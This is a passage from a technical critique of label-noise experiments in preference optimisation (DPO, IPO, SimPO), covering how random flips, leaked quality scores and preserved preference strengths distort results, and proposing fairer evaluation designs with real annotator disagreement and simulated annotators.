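Their length experiment didn't flip any labels, so it is less relevant than it appears. It added pairs in which the chosen response was already much longer than the rejected one. With 30% and 50% such pairs, GPT-4 preferred IPO's answers to the starting model's 45.2% and 43.3% of the time, compared with 36.2% and 35.5% for DPO. The test used 150 prompts, so each of IPO's leads over DPO is only about one and a half standard errors. IPO's answers were also longer than the starting model's more often than DPO's were, so the finite target didn't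 prevent the model from learning the length bias.

### Random flips and annotators' confidence

Random flips are a reasonable test of how well SimPO or IPO handles accidental clicks, because neither method uses information about how reliable a label is. They are a poor test of methods that use annotators' stated confidence, because those methods assume that annotators make more mistakes on pairs they rate as close, while random flips are equally likely whether the stated preference is strong or slight.

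Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are rated as slight preferences and half as strong ones, and 20% of all labels are flipped. The table gives the flipped pairs' share of the total gradient at the start of training, when every gap is zero.

| Wrong labels among slight and strong ratings | Plain loss | Margins of 1 and 3 | Pair weights of 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% (random flips) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
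| 35% and 5% (mostly doubtful pairs) | 20% | 18% | 12.5% |
| 5% and 35% (mostly confident mistakes) | 20% | 22% | 27.5% |

All three datasets have the same noise rate, but confidence makes no difference in the first, helps in the second and hurts in the third. A confidence margin that fails under random flips may still work on annotators' real errors. If it succeeds under random flips, the benefit must come from something other than confidence, such as larger gradients on clear-cut pairs.

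The stated noise rates also leave out errors that were there before. If a share $\nu$ of the original labels is wrong and experimenters flip a share $\eta$ at random, some flips correct existing errors, and the total becomes

$$\nu+\eta-2\nu\eta$$

When 20% of the labels are already wrong, flipping 0, 20 or 40% of the labels gives total error rates of 20, 32 and 44%. Wrong labels therefore already affect the baseline that appears clean, and the measured decline captures only part of their effect.

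### Scores that give the flip away

Methods that use quality scores, such as the score UltraFeedback has for each response, face another problem. Suppose the chosen response has a score of 8 and the rejected one a score of 6. If an experimenter swaps the labels but leaves the scores attached to the responses, the chosen response now has the lower score. The sign of the difference then reveals every flip, and sorting each pair by score would restore all the original labels.

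A method that keeps the sign of the score difference would look extremely robust in a test with deliberately flipped labels. If every pair has a true score difference of 2 and the loss subtracts that difference from the gap, a clean pair starts with a push of 0.88 and a flipped pair with 0.12. With 20% of labels flipped, the flipped pairs supply only 3.3% of the initial push. Offset DPO's logarithm isn't defined for negative differences, so an experimenter who dropped the pairs with negative differences would remove exactly the flipped ones.

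Keeping the original preference strength when flipping the label avoids this leak but creates the opposite problem. If the annotator rated one response "much better", the flip marks the other response "much better", so every flip of a clear-cut pair becomes a confident error. Someone who preferred the wrong response by mistake might have given a weaker rating. The test of geometric-averaged DPO had this problem because it reversed each soft label without changing its strength.

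A flip can also be recognisable from the text. If the chosen responses in a dataset share a recognisable style, as they seem to in HH-Golden, a swapped pair stands out. Methods that look for labels that contradict the model will find such flips more easily than mistakes between two similar responses. Removing near-ties before flipping labels also makes the flips easier to find.

### A fairer experiment

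A fair test would take each label and its confidence from the same judgement. Datasets with several annotators per pair make this possible without artificial flips. Experimenters could train on one annotator's choice and strength rating, and use the other annotators' majority choice as an estimate of the right answer. The training data would then contain real mistakes with the ratings people gave them. Experimenters would have to keep the contested pairs, which filters often remove. They would also have to treat pairs with no clear majority separately, because pairs on which annotators honestly disagree have no right answer.

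A simulated annotator would give more control. Experimenters could take pairs with well-established scores, add random error to each score, and derive both the label and its strength from the noisy scores. Most flips would then fall on near-ties and have low strength ratings. A second version could add accidental clicks unrelated to difficulty, and a third could add a bias towards long answers. All three should have the same overall noise rate, so that comparing them would show which kind of error each method can handle.

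None of the experiments described here tests several margins, or several values of IPO's $\tau$, at the same noise rate. A fair comparison would do this while keeping the rest of the loss fixed, including length normalisation and the reference model. It would also include a control that shuffles the same margins among the pairs. If shuffled margins work as well as the original ones, the benefit comes from larger gradients, not from information about which labels are doubtful.

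Every method should get the same number of tuning runs at each noise rate, with validation labels as noisy as the training labels, because a developer with a noisy dataset has no clean copy to tune on. Several training seeds per setting would show whether differences of three or four points are real. The final evaluation should use clean labels and measure the quality of generated answers as well as ranking accuracy. It should also count how many flipped training pairs each model ranks in the flipped order, which directly measures how much of the wrong data the model has learned.
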